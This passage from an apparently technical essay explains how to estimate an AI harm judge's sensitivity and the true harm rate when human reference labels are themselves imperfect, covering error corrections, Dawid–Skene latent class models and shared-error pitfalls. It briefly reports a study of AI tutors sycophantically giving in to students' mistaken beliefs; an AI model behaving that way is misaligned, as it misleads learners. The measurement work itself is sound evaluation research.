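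The sensitivity estimate is still uncertain because it depends heavily on the single harmful item the reviewer found among the agreed passes. If the reviewer had found none, the estimate would be 95.2%, and if two, 87.7%. Chance variation in that count alone gives a plausible range of about 77% to 95%. This design nearly halves the standard error of the harm rate compared with having the reviewer read 768 items chosen purely at random, but it is hardly more precise for sensitivity. Alonzo and Pepe likewise found that the share of double negatives retested strongly affects the precision of sensitivity estimates and barely affects that of specificity estimates. A team can improve precision by drawing more of its sample from the agreed passes where the judge's confidence was lowest, as long as it records each item's chance of selection.

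The reviewer's own false alarms are a greater danger. A specialist with 99% specificity would wrongly flag four or five of the 446 agreed passes. Each counts as eight items, so together they would add about 36 misses that never happened and lower the estimated sensitivity to about 77%. If errors are independent, this specialist would put the judge's sensitivity in the running example at 75.8% after reading everything, but at 91.5% after reading only the disagreements. The FDA therefore requires the resolver to be a reference standard, and Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2019), in *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, call for more research on whether sampling agreements removes enough of the bias. As a safeguard for harm labels, a second specialist can check every agreed pass that the first one overturns, only about six items in this example.

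Once a team has the sample, it also has to apply the weights. *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) tested whether AI tutors give in when a student presses them to accept a mistaken belief. Two AI judges scored 4,529 responses and disagreed on 530. The researchers reviewed all 530, plus a random sample of agreements that yielded 98 usable responses. Both judges had passed all 98, and the researchers overturned 10 of those passes.

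The reported rate at which the tutors gave in is 14.1%. This includes corrections to the ten overturned labels but still counts as passes nearly 3,800 unreviewed responses that both judges had passed. If the sample is representative, about 400 of the responses that both judges passed were failures, and the rate is close to 23%, with a plausible range of 19% to 29%.

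## Correcting the judge's score with known human error rates

Having a specialist reread a sample of agreed and disputed items takes time in every evaluation. A team that already knows how often its reviewers err can instead correct the judge's score by arithmetic. In the running example, the reviewer flags 85% of harmful items and 3% of harmless ones, and the judge's apparent sensitivity is 55.9%. If the judge and the reviewer err independently, the team can use those two reviewer rates and the two-by-two table to recover the judge's true sensitivity of 90%.

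### How the correction works

Of 40,000 items, the reviewer flagged 2,840, the judge flagged 3,700, and both flagged 1,587. The first step is to work out how many items are harmful. If none were, the reviewer would have flagged 3% of them, or 1,200. The actual count is 1,640 higher. Each harmful item raises the expected number of flags by 0.85 − 0.03 = 0.82, so there must be 1,640 / 0.82 = 2,000 harmful items.

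The second step repeats this calculation for the 3,700 items that the judge flagged. If all of them were harmless, the reviewer would have flagged 111. The reviewer flagged 1,476 more than that, so 1,476 / 0.82 = 1,800 of the 3,700 items are harmful. The judge therefore caught 1,800 of the 2,000 harmful items, or 90%.

Dividing the second result by the first cancels the 0.82. With g for the share of items that both flag,

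Se_J = [g − (1 − Sp_H) · q] / [r − (1 − Sp_H)]

Sp_J = [Se_H · (1 − q) − (r − g)] / (Se_H − r).

The judge's corrected sensitivity depends on the human reviewers' specificity but not their sensitivity, and its corrected specificity depends on their sensitivity but not their specificity. So a team that wants to know how much harm its judge misses needs an accurate false-alarm rate for its reviewers, but doesn't need to know how much harm the reviewers miss.

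Gart and Buck published this correction for disease screening in 1966, and Staquet, Rozencweig and colleagues published a version that uses patient counts in 1981. Sherwin derived the correction again because the earlier papers left out too many steps for readers to check the derivations, and found that all three versions agree.

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* applies the same idea to AI judges in an appendix. Let x be the share of all items that are harmful and flagged by the judge, and y the share that are harmless and flagged by the judge. Then

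share that both flag = Se_H · x + (1 − Sp_H) · y

share that only the judge flags = (1 − Se_H) · x + Sp_H · y.

The paper writes the four human rates as a matrix and inverts it to find x and y. This works unless Se_H + Sp_H = 1, which would mean the reviewer flags harmful and harmless items at the same rate. In the running example, x is 4.5%, or the same 1,800 items as before. The paper does not test the correction on real human labels, because its experiments use multiple-choice questions with known answers.

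The first step also corrects the harm rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* corrects only for the judge's errors, which gives 7.1%, the rate at which the reviewer would flag harm. Applying the prevalence formula from *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978) a second time, now with the reviewer's error rates, gives (0.071 − 0.03) / 0.82 = 5%. This step uses only the reviewer's flags and error rates, so it gives the right harm rate even if the judge repeats all the reviewer's mistakes, although the judge's corrected sensitivity and specificity can be wrong in that case.

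### Simulations and a reanalysis

Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2021), in *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard*, tested the correction on simulated patients, 30% of whom had the disease. They drew 200 random samples at sizes from 50 to 1,000 and applied the correction using the reference's exact error rates. The reference was more accurate than the new test in one setting, less accurate in another and equally accurate in a third. When the two tests' errors were independent, the corrected figures were close to the true values in all three settings, while the uncorrected sensitivity was more than 10 points too low. When the new test was more accurate than the reference, the corrected sensitivity was slightly too high in samples of 200 or fewer.

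The researchers then varied the share of patients with the disease from 0% to 100%. When the share was below 10% or above 90%, the correction could give impossible sensitivities or specificities, below 0% or above 100%. When 1% or 2% of patients had the disease, the average corrected sensitivity was in the trillions. The formula divides by the number of reference positives minus the expected number of false alarms, and this difference can be almost zero when so few patients are sick.

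The correction also failed when the two tests tended to be wrong about the same patients. In one simulation, the new test was right 80% of the time and the reference 90%, and their results had a covariance of 0.05 among both sick and healthy patients. If 30% of patients are sick, the formula estimates the new test's sensitivity at 101%, when the true value is 80%.

A second correction, attributed to Brenner, did worse than no correction. Sherwin thinks Umemneku Chikere and colleagues misread Brenner's equations, which convert true accuracy into apparent accuracy. Applying them to accuracy that is already apparent would add the distortion a second time.

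Umemneku Chikere and colleagues also reanalyzed a study of 261 patients with HIV, in which a cell-sample test looked for precancerous changes in the anus. The reference was a small tissue biopsy. The test was positive in 40 of the 62 patients with a positive biopsy, an apparent sensitivity of 0.65. Assuming that the biopsy had 74% sensitivity and 91% specificity, the corrected figure is

(40 − 0.09 × 62) / (62 − 0.09 × 261) = 0.89.

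A clinic could reasonably use a test differently if it catches 89% of cases rather than 65%. But the 89% depends on a biopsy specificity of 91%, which came from a study of cervical biopsies. If the specificity of anal biopsies were 95%, the corrected sensitivity would be 75%, and if it were 88%, the formula would give an impossible 106%. The published confidence interval of 79% to 95% leaves out this uncertainty because it was calculated as if the biopsy's error rates were known exactly.

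### Why the correction is fragile when harm is rare

Harm judges are usually used at harm rates where the correction is least reliable. In the running example, using the correct human specificity of 97% recovers the judge's true sensitivity of 90%. Assuming a human specificity of 98% instead gives a judge sensitivity of 74%, and assuming 96% gives an impossible 116%. The next table repeats the calculation at other harm rates.

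| True harm rate | Assuming Sp_H = 98% | Assuming Sp_H = 97% (correct) | Assuming Sp_H = 96% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 44% | 90% | Negative |
| 5% | 74% | 90% | 116% |
| 20% | 86% | 90% | 94% |
| 50% | 89% | 90% | 91% |

At a 5% harm rate, the reviewer flags 7.1% of items and the correction subtracts 3% as false alarms, leaving 4.1%. A one-point error in the 3% would change that remainder by about a quarter. By contrast, a 10-point error in the estimate of the reviewer's sensitivity would leave the judge's corrected sensitivity unchanged and move its specificity by only about half a point.

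Real harm rates can be lower still. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) reports that people judged 2.7% of randomly chosen posts on the social network Bluesky to be unsafe. Two of the researchers labeled each post, and a third settled disagreements. If this procedure wrongly flagged 2.7% of harmless posts, every unsafe label could be a false alarm. A team correcting a judge's sensitivity on such data would need to know the labelers' false-alarm rate to within a small fraction of a percentage point.

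A team can avoid this instability by measuring sensitivity on a set with many more harmful items, since the correction is stable when half the items are harmful. This works only if the harmful items are as difficult as those in ordinary traffic and the team selects them without using the judge or the reviewer.

Impossible values at least show the team that something is wrong. In another study that Umemneku Chikere and colleagues reanalyzed, about 5% of children's teeth had deep decay, and the corrected sensitivities of two detection devices were 104% and 109%. However, impossible values don't always appear in the reported results. One of Sherwin's worked examples reports a corrected specificity of 1.00, but the formula gives 1.015 for the same numbers.

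Shared errors can also cause impossible values. If the judge and the reviewer in the running example share errors at half the maximum possible level, the formula gives a sensitivity of 128%, even with the correct human error rates. At a tenth of the maximum, it gives 97.6%, which looks believable but is nearly 8 points too high.

### Where human error rates come from

To measure a reviewer's errors, a team seems to need a better reference, whose own errors would also need measuring. Obradović (2022), in *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests*, accepts that this looks circular but points out that the usual alternative, assuming a perfect reference, is at least as strong an assumption. Teams that label harm have several possible sources of error rates.

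**Adjudicated subsets.** A specialist can relabel some of the reviewer's items. *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* (2024) describes such a check on 500 comments expert reviewers had labeled. Up to 2% of the comments flagged under each policy may have been harmless, and 8% of the comments the experts had not flagged may have violated a policy. The researchers concluded that they could treat the original labels as correct.

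These percentages give the share of each kind of label that is wrong. Converting them to Se_H and Sp_H requires the share of comments that reviewers flag. Suppose 1% of flags and 8% of passes are wrong. If reviewers flagged half of all comments, their sensitivity would be 93%. If they flagged 5%, it would be 39%, because the wrong passes would outnumber the correct flags.

The specialist also makes mistakes, and some items have no answer that a specialist could find. *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts* (2026) notes that a text may lack the information a definition requires. For example, if the policy defines harassment by intent, a single message may not show what the sender intended.

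If a specialist has relabeled a random subset of the items the judge labeled, the team can score the judge directly against the specialist's labels on that subset. This avoids the independence assumption. It can also show whether the judge errs more often on items the reviewer got wrong, in which case the correction is unsafe.

**Seeded items.** Labeling companies often mix in items whose answers they already know. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) says that the answers should be certain and the items should resemble the rest of the work. These requirements conflict for harm labels, because items whose answers are certain tend to be easier than the rest. *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* (2021) warns that workers can collectively identify seeded items and take more care over them. *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023) says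 that a small set of known answers may give an inaccurate estimate of a worker's reliability.

**Repeated labels.** Asking the same reviewer twice reveals careless mistakes, and asking several reviewers also reveals differences between them. *Surrogate Representation Inference for Text and Image Annotations* (2025) proposes a method that works without perfect labels if each item has several possibly wrong ones and further assumptions hold. The method is motivated by random mistakes in applying a clear coding rule. Repeated labels don't reveal a misreading that all the reviewers share. If the reviewers had all learned to flag news reports that quote threats, as in the earlier example, repeated labels would suggest a specificity of about 99% instead of the true 97%.

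Easy seeded items and repeated labels both tend to make reviewers look more accurate than they are, which makes the correction too small. In the running example, assuming a reviewer specificity of 99% raises the judge's estimated sensitivity only from 55.9% to 63.5%. A team could mistake 63.5% for the true sensitivity even though most of the error remains.

### Why more labels do not remove the uncertainty

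Suppose an adjudicated set contains m₁ harmful and m₀ harmless items, and the team uses it to estimate the reviewers' error rates. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* gives an approximate variance for the corrected rate. In the notation used here, it is

Var(π) ≈ [Var(r) + π² · Se_H(1 − Se_H)/m₁ + (1 − π)² · Sp_H(1 − Sp_H)/m₀] / (Se_H + Sp_H − 1)².

Var(r) is the uncertainty in the share of items that reviewers flag, and it shrinks as they label more items. The other two terms depend only on the size of the adjudicated set. The next table applies the formula to the running example, with 100 adjudicated harmful items in both columns.

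| Items labeled by ordinary reviewers | Standard error with 500 adjudicated harmless items | Standard error with 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.3 points | 1.1 points |
| 10,000 | 1.0 points | 0.5 points |
| 100,000 | 0.9 points | 0.4 points |
| Unlimited | 0.9 points | 0.4 points |

With 500 adjudicated harmless items, the 95% interval for the harm rate cannot be narrower than about 3.2% to 6.8%, no matter how many items the reviewers label or the judge scores.

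Almost all of this remaining uncertainty comes from the reviewers' false-alarm rate. The paper derives the best mix of items for measuring a judge's error rates. By the same rule, the best mix for measuring these reviewers' error rates is about nine harmless items for every harmful one. Teams may be tempted to spend their specialists' time on harmful content instead.

The judge's sensitivity is much harder to estimate precisely than the harm rate. Near the true values, an error of 0.1 percentage points in the human false-alarm rate changes the judge's corrected sensitivity by about 2 points. To keep this source of uncertainty within 5 points either way, a team would need about 17,000 adjudicated harmless items. A team with that many could instead score the judge directly against them and a smaller adjudicated set of harmful items.

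### Reporting a range

A team that knows its reviewers' error rates only roughly can still report every result that a plausible range of those rates allows. *The Role of AI-Based Software BrainScan* (Halil, Sitnikov and colleagues, 2026) did this for an AI system that looks for strokes on head scans. The system detected 119 of the 201 scans that the reference counted as strokes, a sensitivity of 59.2%. The researchers recalculated the sensitivity under nine combinations of error rates for the reference. Three combinations gave possible results, with sensitivities from 59.6% to 72.8%.

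The other six combinations gave impossible values. Halil and colleagues concluded that the reference must have a sensitivity above about 98.3%. That conclusion assumes that the system's errors are independent of the reference's. Early strokes can be invisible on these scans, so the system and the radiologists may have missed the same patients, and not every patient had the follow-up that might have caught them. If so, the reference could be much less sensitive than 98.3%. When the researchers instead drew error rates at random from a range they considered realistic, only 15 of 50,000 draws gave possible results. This is as much a reason to doubt that the errors are independent as it is to trust the reference.

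Obradović calculates the narrowest possible range for a test's true error rate without assuming that the test's errors are independent of the reference's. In one study, a rapid COVID-19 test appeared to miss 15.4% of infections when compared with PCR. If PCR detects 90% of infections and never gives a false positive, the rapid test's true miss rate was between 20% and 23.9%.

Harm reviewers do raise false alarms, which makes the range far wider. In the running example, the judge's sensitivity could be anywhere from 22% to 94% even if the human error rates are known exactly, because anywhere from none to all of the reviewer's 1,140 false alarms could be among the 1,587 items that both flagged. Obradović also considers the assumption that a test repeats the reference's errors more often than not. This assumption might suit a judge trained on the same reviewers' labels, and it would lower the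 top of the range to 58%.

The next table shows what a team could report if it knew only that its reviewers' sensitivity was between 80% and 90% and their specificity between 96% and 98%.

| Quantity | Independent errors | Errors possibly shared |
|---|---|---|
| Harm rate | 4.2% to 6.5% | 3.6% to 6.5% |
| Judge's specificity | 94.7% to 95.3% | 90.5% to 95.7% |
| Judge's sensitivity | 74% to 100% | 3% to 100% |

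The independent column leaves out human specificities below about 96.5%, because they would put the judge's sensitivity above 100%. The harm rate and the judge's specificity remain useful in both columns, but the last cell gives almost no information about how much harm the judge misses.

A specialist can narrow the sensitivity range by reading a sample of the items that both the judge and the reviewer flagged. In the running example, 3.6% of those items are harmless. If the team knew both that figure and the exact human error rates, the judge's sensitivity would have to be between 76.5% and 91.5%, whether or not the judge and the reviewer share errors.

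## Modelling human and AI labels as noisy readings of a hidden truth

The correction in the previous section works only if a team already knows how often its reviewers err. A latent class model doesn't need those error rates in advance. It treats each item's true status as hidden and every label, human or AI, as a noisy measurement of that status, and it estimates the harm rate and all the raters' error rates together.

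The best argument for this approach is that no rater is reliable enough to be the standard. Specialists make mistakes, and a good judge may be more accurate than the crowd workers who supply its reference labels. A latent class model can reveal that the judge is better, which collecting more crowd labels would not do. The model also gives careless reviewers less weight without anyone having to identify them first, and it requires no specialist time.

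It may seem impossible to measure accuracy without any correct answers. The information comes from how often the raters agree. Call sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 a rater's gap, since it equals the share of harmful items that the rater flags minus the share of harmless ones. If raters A and B err independently, then

share both flag − (share A flags × share B flags) = π(1 − π) · gap_A · gap_B.

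Suppose two equally accurate reviewers and the judge each label all 40,000 items in the running example. The left side is 3.31 percentage points for the first reviewer and the judge, and 3.19 points for the two reviewers. Dividing the first figure by the second leaves only the ratio of the judge's gap to the second reviewer's, which is 1.037. The judge therefore separates harmful from harmless items slightly better than the second reviewer does (a gap of 0.85 against 0.82), although nobody has established which items are harmful.

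### One round of the Dawid–Skene algorithm

The standard version of the model comes from Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, who were concerned with errors in patient records. It handles any number of raters and categories. For yes-or-no labels, let x_im be 1 if rater m flags item i and 0 if not. The likelihood, which is the probability of all the observed labels, is

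L = ∏_i [ π · ∏_m Se_m^(x_im) · (1 − Se_m)^(1 − x_im) + (1 − π) · ∏_m (1 − Sp_m)^(x_im) · Sp_m^(1 − x_im) ].

Inside the brackets, the first term is the probability that the item is harmful and gets exactly these labels, and the second is the probability that it is harmless and gets them. Multiplying the raters' rates together within each term assumes conditional independence. The best estimates are the values of π, Se_m and Sp_m that maximise L.

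Dawid and Skene find those values with expectation-maximization (EM), an algorithm that repeats two steps. The E-step uses the current rates to calculate p_i, the probability that item i is harmful. The M-step recalculates the rates, counting an item with p_i = 0.8 as 0.8 of a harmful item and 0.2 of a harmless one:

π = average of p_i

Se_m = Σ p_i · x_im / Σ p_i

Sp_m = Σ (1 − p_i)(1 − x_im) / Σ (1 − p_i).

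The algorithm can start from a majority vote among the three raters. In the running example, the majority labels 2,049 items (5.1%) harmful. Measured against those labels, the judge has 91.4% sensitivity and 95.2% specificity, and each reviewer has 86.1% sensitivity and 97.2% specificity. The next table shows the E-step that follows.

| Reviewers who flag | Judge | Items | Starting label | Probability of harm after the E-step | Expected harmful items |
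|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Flags | 1,302 | Harmful | 99.9% | 1,301 |
| Both | Passes | 177 | Harmful | 82% | 145 |
| One | Flags | 570 | Harmful | 82% | 465 |
| One | Passes | 2,152 | Harmless | 2.1% | 45 |
| Neither | Flags | 1,828 | Harmless | 2.1% | 38 |
| Neither | Passes | 33,971 | Harmless | 0.01% | 3 |

The last column adds up to 1,997 harmful items, or 5.0% of all items. The judge flagged 1,301 + 465 + 38 = 1,804 of them, so the M-step lowers the estimate of its sensitivity from 91.4% to 90.3%. The estimate for each reviewer falls from 86.1% to 85.2%. Further rounds bring the estimates to the true values of 90% and 85%.

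### The judge's part in defining the truth

As an example of the E-step, suppose one reviewer labels an item harmful and the other labels it harmless. With the true rates of the running example, the probability that the item is harmful and gets these labels is 0.05 × 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.0064. The probability that it is harmless and gets them is 0.95 × 0.03 × 0.97 = 0.0276. Given these labels, the probability that the item is harmful is therefore 0.0064 / (0.0064 + 0.0276), or 19%.

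The judge flags 90% of harmful items and 5% of harmless ones, so a "harmful" verdict multiplies the odds of harm by 18. When the reviewers split, this raises the probability of harm to 81%, whereas a "harmless" verdict would lower it to 2.4%.

The judge therefore helps define the truth it is scored against, which is what caused incorporation bias in expert panels. Here it causes no bias as long as the raters err independently, because the algorithm allows for the judge's mistakes. Of the 570 items that the judge and one reviewer flagged, the algorithm counts only 465 as harmful. The bias returns if a team rounds each probability to a yes or a no and scores the judge against those labels. In this example, rounding gives the same labels as the majority vote, and so the same sensitivity of 91.4%. The bias is small here, but it becomes serious when the raters' errors are not independent.

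### What the data can determine

Labels from one human and one judge are not enough to determine the model's five unknowns, which are the harm rate and two error rates for each rater. The two-by-two table of their labels has four cells, but only three can vary freely because the cells must add up to the total. Very different explanations therefore fit the table equally well. Each row below exactly reproduces the running example's table of one reviewer and the judge.

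| Explanation | Harm rate | Judge's Se | Judge's Sp | Reviewer's Se | Reviewer's Sp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The true rates | 5% | 90% | 95% | 85% | 97% |
| The reviewer never errs | 7.1% | 55.9% | 94.3% | 100% | 100% |
| The judge never errs | 9.25% | 100% | 100% | 42.9% | 96.5% |

Treating the human as the standard amounts to choosing the second row, and nothing in the data favors it over the third.

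A third rater provides just enough data to estimate all the unknowns. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* explains that three tests produce eight patterns of results, which give seven free frequencies for seven unknowns. Two reviewers and a judge therefore leave no spare data to test the assumptions. A fourth rater gives 15 free frequencies for nine unknowns.

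Even then, each solution has a mirror image, with harmful and harmless swapped, that has the same likelihood. In the running example, a harm rate of 95% and a judge with 5% sensitivity and 10% specificity would fit just as well, if the reviewers' sensitivity and specificity were reversed in the same way. *Use of latent class models to accommodate inter-laboratory variation* notes that outside knowledge usually makes it easy to choose between the two. It is normally enough to assume that the raters do better than chance.

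Hui and Walter showed in 1980 that two raters can be enough if they label two populations with different rates of the condition. Suppose the reviewer and the judge both label ordinary traffic, with 5% harm, and user-reported posts, with 20% harm. Tabulating the reviewer's labels against the judge's for each population gives six free frequencies, which equals the number of unknowns: two harm rates and four error rates. *Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* lists the method's three assumptions: the condition is more common in one population than in the other, each test is equally accurate in both, and the tests err independently.

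Assuming equal accuracy is hard to defend for harm labels, because reported posts are often borderline. If both raters' false-alarm rates double on the reported posts, to 6% for the reviewer and 10% for the judge, the method estimates harm rates of 7.4% and 30% instead of 5% and 20%. It also estimates the judge's sensitivity at 78% instead of 90%, and these wrong estimates fit both tables exactly.

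*Online Performance Estimation with Unlabeled Data* (2024) tried the method on two machine-learning classifiers that identify malignant breast tumors. The researchers split the tumors into two groups by clustering them on their measured features. The estimated share of malignant tumors was 81.9% in one group (true share 63.5%) and 3.5% in the other (true share 12.2%). The clustering may have separated easy cases from hard ones, so that the classifiers were more accurate in one group than in the other.

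Bayesian versions of the model, such as that of Joseph, Gyorkos and Coupal (1995), use prior knowledge to fill the gap. The analyst states in advance how plausible each value of each rate is, for example that the reviewer's specificity is probably between 96% and 98%. The method multiplies these prior probabilities by the likelihood to get updated ones. In *Confusion Matrices and Accuracy Statistics for Binary Classifiers Using Unlabeled Data*, Evans (2022) applies this method to two AI classifiers and one unlabeled dataset, and says that the method needs enough prior information about the classifiers or the prevalence.

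With only two raters, more data cannot replace that information. Once the analyst fixes the reviewer's two error rates, three unknowns remain to be solved from three frequencies, as in the correction from the previous section. A Bayesian analysis would leave nearly the same wide range for the judge's sensitivity however many items the two raters labeled, but it would weigh the values in that range by their plausibility instead of reporting only the two ends.

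### When raters share a misreading

All these methods treat agreement as a sign of accuracy, so they give misleading estimates when raters make the same mistakes. For example, the misreading that makes reviewers flag news reports that quote threats accounts for two percentage points of their 3% false-alarm rate. The next table shows the three-rater model's estimates for two cases. In the first, both reviewers share this misreading and the judge does not. In the second, the judge shares it with reviewer 1, perhaps because it was trained on reviewer 1's labels, and reviewer 2 reads the policy correctly.

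| | True value | Both reviewers share the misreading | Judge and reviewer 1 share it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm rate | 5% | 7.6% | 7.5% |
| Judge's sensitivity | 90% | 61% | 90% |
| Judge's specificity | 95% | 95% | 97.3% |
| Reviewer 1's sensitivity | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| Reviewer 1's specificity | 97% | 99.3% | 99.2% |
| Reviewer 2's sensitivity | 85% | 85% | 58% |
| Reviewer 2's specificity | 97% | 99.3% | 97% |

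In both cases, the hidden class now includes the news reports. The estimates therefore overstate the accuracy of the raters who misread the policy, and the one who read it correctly appears to miss a large share of the harm. In the second case, a team might conclude that reviewer 2 needed retraining. The team could not detect the error from the labels alone, because the estimates reproduce the frequencies of all eight label patterns exactly.

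The model's probabilities for individual items are also badly overconfident. In the first case, 870 of the 40,000 items are flagged by both reviewers but passed by the judge. The model gives each of these a 99.8% probability of being harmful, but only 17% of them are. The judge was right to pass the other 83%, but the model counts them as misses.

### Repeated verdicts from one judge

A team short of raters might run the same judge several times on each item and treat the runs as separate raters. Zhang and Martinez (2026) tested this in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, using seven open-weight models to judge whether answers to reasoning questions matched reference answers. Each model judged 250 items ten times under each of three prompts, for a total of 52,500 judgments, which they compared with human labels.

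The runs mostly repeated one another. On the 150 items from the easier of the two benchmarks, the correlation between two verdicts on the same item, ρ, was between 0.50 and 0.93 among items of the same true status. The number of independent verdicts that N correlated ones are worth is

N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ].

By this formula, ten verdicts were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. Running the judge more often hardly helps, because the equivalent number of independent verdicts can never exceed 1/ρ.

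A standard latent class model that ignores this correlation underestimated the total error rate (false acceptances plus false rejections) in all 42 combinations of model, prompt and benchmark. Its 95% intervals for the false-acceptance rate never contained the value calculated from the human labels. These errors arise because a judge that repeats its own mistakes gives most items either ten acceptances or none, as a nearly perfect judge would.

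Zhang and Martinez therefore give every item its own probability of acceptance, drawn from a beta distribution over the values from 0 to 1. The distribution's average depends on whether the item is truly positive or negative. The ten verdicts are independent only once that probability is fixed. This beta-binomial model adds one unknown, ρ, and estimating it takes at least five verdicts per item. On the easier benchmark, the model's 95% intervals for both the prevalence and the false-acceptance rate contained the human-label value about 90% of the time.

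The improvement came largely from wider intervals. The new model's intervals for the false-acceptance rate were 53 percentage points wide on average, compared with four for the standard model. Such wide intervals would seldom help a team choose between two judges. In simulations with a correlation of 0.75, the new model still underestimated the total error rate by about 10 points.

The judge's gap mattered most. The error in estimated prevalence averaged 2.7 percentage points for gaps above 0.8 and 33.5 points for gaps below 0.2. In seven settings without a reference answer, the judge did no better than chance or was more often wrong than right, and the model then ranked the items in reverse. Zhang and Martinez treat the human labels as correct throughout, although they found some hard to adjudicate. They suggest adding the human labels to the model as a second imperfect measurement.

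### Good fit and wrong answers

With four or more raters, there are more frequencies than unknowns, so an analyst can check whether the model reproduces the observed label patterns. If it does not, the raters probably share errors. This check often misses shared errors, however. In *Problems in detecting misfit of latent class models in diagnostic research*, van Smeden, Oberski and colleagues (2016) simulated data based on three real medical examples. They found that tests of fit lacked the power to detect important violations of independence at the usual sample sizes, and that the estimates could be biased even when the model appeared to fit. An earlier review, *Latent Class Models in Diagnostic Studies When There is No Reference Standard* (2014), found that published studies often report too little about fit for readers to judge their conclusions.

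Careful medical work shows how much is needed to do better. Asselineau, Paye and colleagues (2018), in *Different latent class models were used and evaluated for assessing the accuracy*, studied five tests for campylobacter, a bacterium that causes diarrhea, in 623 patients. One was culture, the usual reference. Three others used antibodies to detect the bacterium, so the researchers had a biological reason to expect those three to share errors. They compared a model in which all five tests err independently with one that adds a hidden quantity u for each patient, which makes the three antibody tests more or less likely to be positive together. The chance of a positive result on one of these tests is then

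Φ(a + σu),

where Φ converts any number into a probability, a depends on the test and on whether the patient is infected, and σ measures how strongly the three tests share errors.

The independent model clearly failed the checks. The model with shared errors narrowly passed, although two pairs of tests still agreed more than it predicted. This model estimated culture's sensitivity at 82% (95% interval 70% to 90%). Two of the antibody tests had estimated sensitivities and specificities above 97%. Using culture as the reference had understated both measures for every other test.

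A team labeling harm could do the same with at least four raters and a good idea of which are likely to share errors, such as reviewers with the same trainer or judges built on the same model. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* recommends specifying in advance which tests are likely to share errors, based on how the tests work. The team would also have to choose how to model the shared errors, and Albert and Dodd (2004) warned about relying on such choices in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models*. *Latent class multivariate probit and latent trait models for evaluating test accuracy* (2025) notes that researchers still do not know which of the two leading models for shared errors generally performs better.

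When harm is rare, agreement between several models is weak evidence that their estimates are right. *Latent Class Analysis*, a simulation study of tests for the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, found that when the disease was rare and the models fitted poorly, estimates of prevalence and sensitivity could be unreliable even when different models agreed.

If a team cannot defend any assumption about shared errors, the labels alone are consistent with any harm rate from 0% to 100%, because either hidden group, harmful or harmless, could produce the observed mix of labels by itself. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) concludes that only bounds are then possible, and that they must rest on outside evidence about the raters' accuracy. The team is then back to reporting ranges, as in the previous section, and needs the adjudicated labels that the latent class model was supposed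 to make unnecessary.

### Anchoring with adjudicated labels

A compromise is to give the model a small set of adjudicated items. The algorithm fixes p_i at 1 for items a specialist has labeled harmful, leaving only the first term in the brackets of the likelihood, and at 0 for items labeled harmless, leaving only the second. The true classes of the other items stay hidden. This rules out the mirror-image solution and gives the hidden class a definite meaning.

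A few true labels can greatly improve a weakly determined prevalence estimate. In three settings where Zhang and Martinez's judges had gaps of about 0.16, revealing the true status of 5% of the items (five to seven per setting) cut the average error in prevalence from 28.6 percentage points to 3.0. A random sample would help less, because the researchers chose the labeled items in proportion to the true classes. The labels did not help classify the remaining items. The chance that the model ranked a positive item above a negative one fell from 65% to 52%, because with so few labels it sometimes got the direction wrong. Where the gap was about 0.62 or 0.91, the prevalence estimates were already good, and the labels changed them little.

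Anchoring helps much less when reviewers share a misreading. Suppose both reviewers in the running example flag news reports, and a specialist adjudicates 200 random items. About four of those items would be harmless news reports that both reviewers had flagged. Each of the other 39,800 items has as much weight in the likelihood as an adjudicated one, so the estimates would stay close to the wrong values.

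The specialist would do better to test the model's most confident predictions. The model predicts that nearly all the items that both reviewers flagged and the judge passed are harmful. A specialist who read 20 of them would find about three harmful ones. This would expose the misreading with a tenth of the work that the random sample requires.

Al Mujahid, Chatterjee and Imran (2026), in *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories*, used anchoring on a large scale, though not to judge harm. They collected 35,278 code comments in which programmers mentioned using AI, to find out what kind of task the AI had helped with. Two people labeled 500 comments by hand. Two open-weight models, Gemma 4 and Nemotron 3 Super, labeled all the comments and disagreed on the task for a third of them. The researchers combined the two models' labels with the Dawid–Skene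 algorithm, using 400 of the human labels to set its starting values.

They held out the other 100 human labels to check the combined labels. Agreement was 0.70 for the type of task and 0.81 for the kind of help the AI gave, on a scale that, like kappa, corrects for chance. The two human coders had agreed with each other at 0.76 and 0.66 before they settled their differences. The combined labels thus seem about as consistent with the final human codes as one coder was with the other, although a test on 100 comments is not very precise.

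The hidden-truth model used seven categories, six for types of task and one "false positive" label for comments that did not really describe AI use. With two raters, this gives 48 free frequencies for estimating 90 unknowns, so the results depend heavily on the starting values and on the built-in assumption that the AI models are usually right. The human coders had removed false positives from their sample and replaced them, so the 400 anchors included no examples of that category. The algorithm still assigned 7,697 comments to it, and the 100 held-out comments could not test those decisions.

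The combined labels also differ from the human ones. People classed 5.2% of their 500 comments as finding or fixing bugs, compared with 1.4% of the comments in the final collection. For improving existing code, the shares were 4.0% and 14.6%. The human-coded comments were a random sample, so chance cannot explain differences this large. Al Mujahid and colleagues take the low figure for bugs as a sign that programmers seldom ask AI for that kind of help, but errors shared by the two models would produce the same pattern.

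Once a team has many adjudicated labels, it may not need a hidden-truth model. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) combined panels of 38 to 174 AI judges picking the better of two answers, and used the known correct choices for half of the items to calibrate the combined scores. After calibration, the Dawid–Skene algorithm performed much like a simpler method that weights each judge by its measured accuracy.

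### What the hidden class represents

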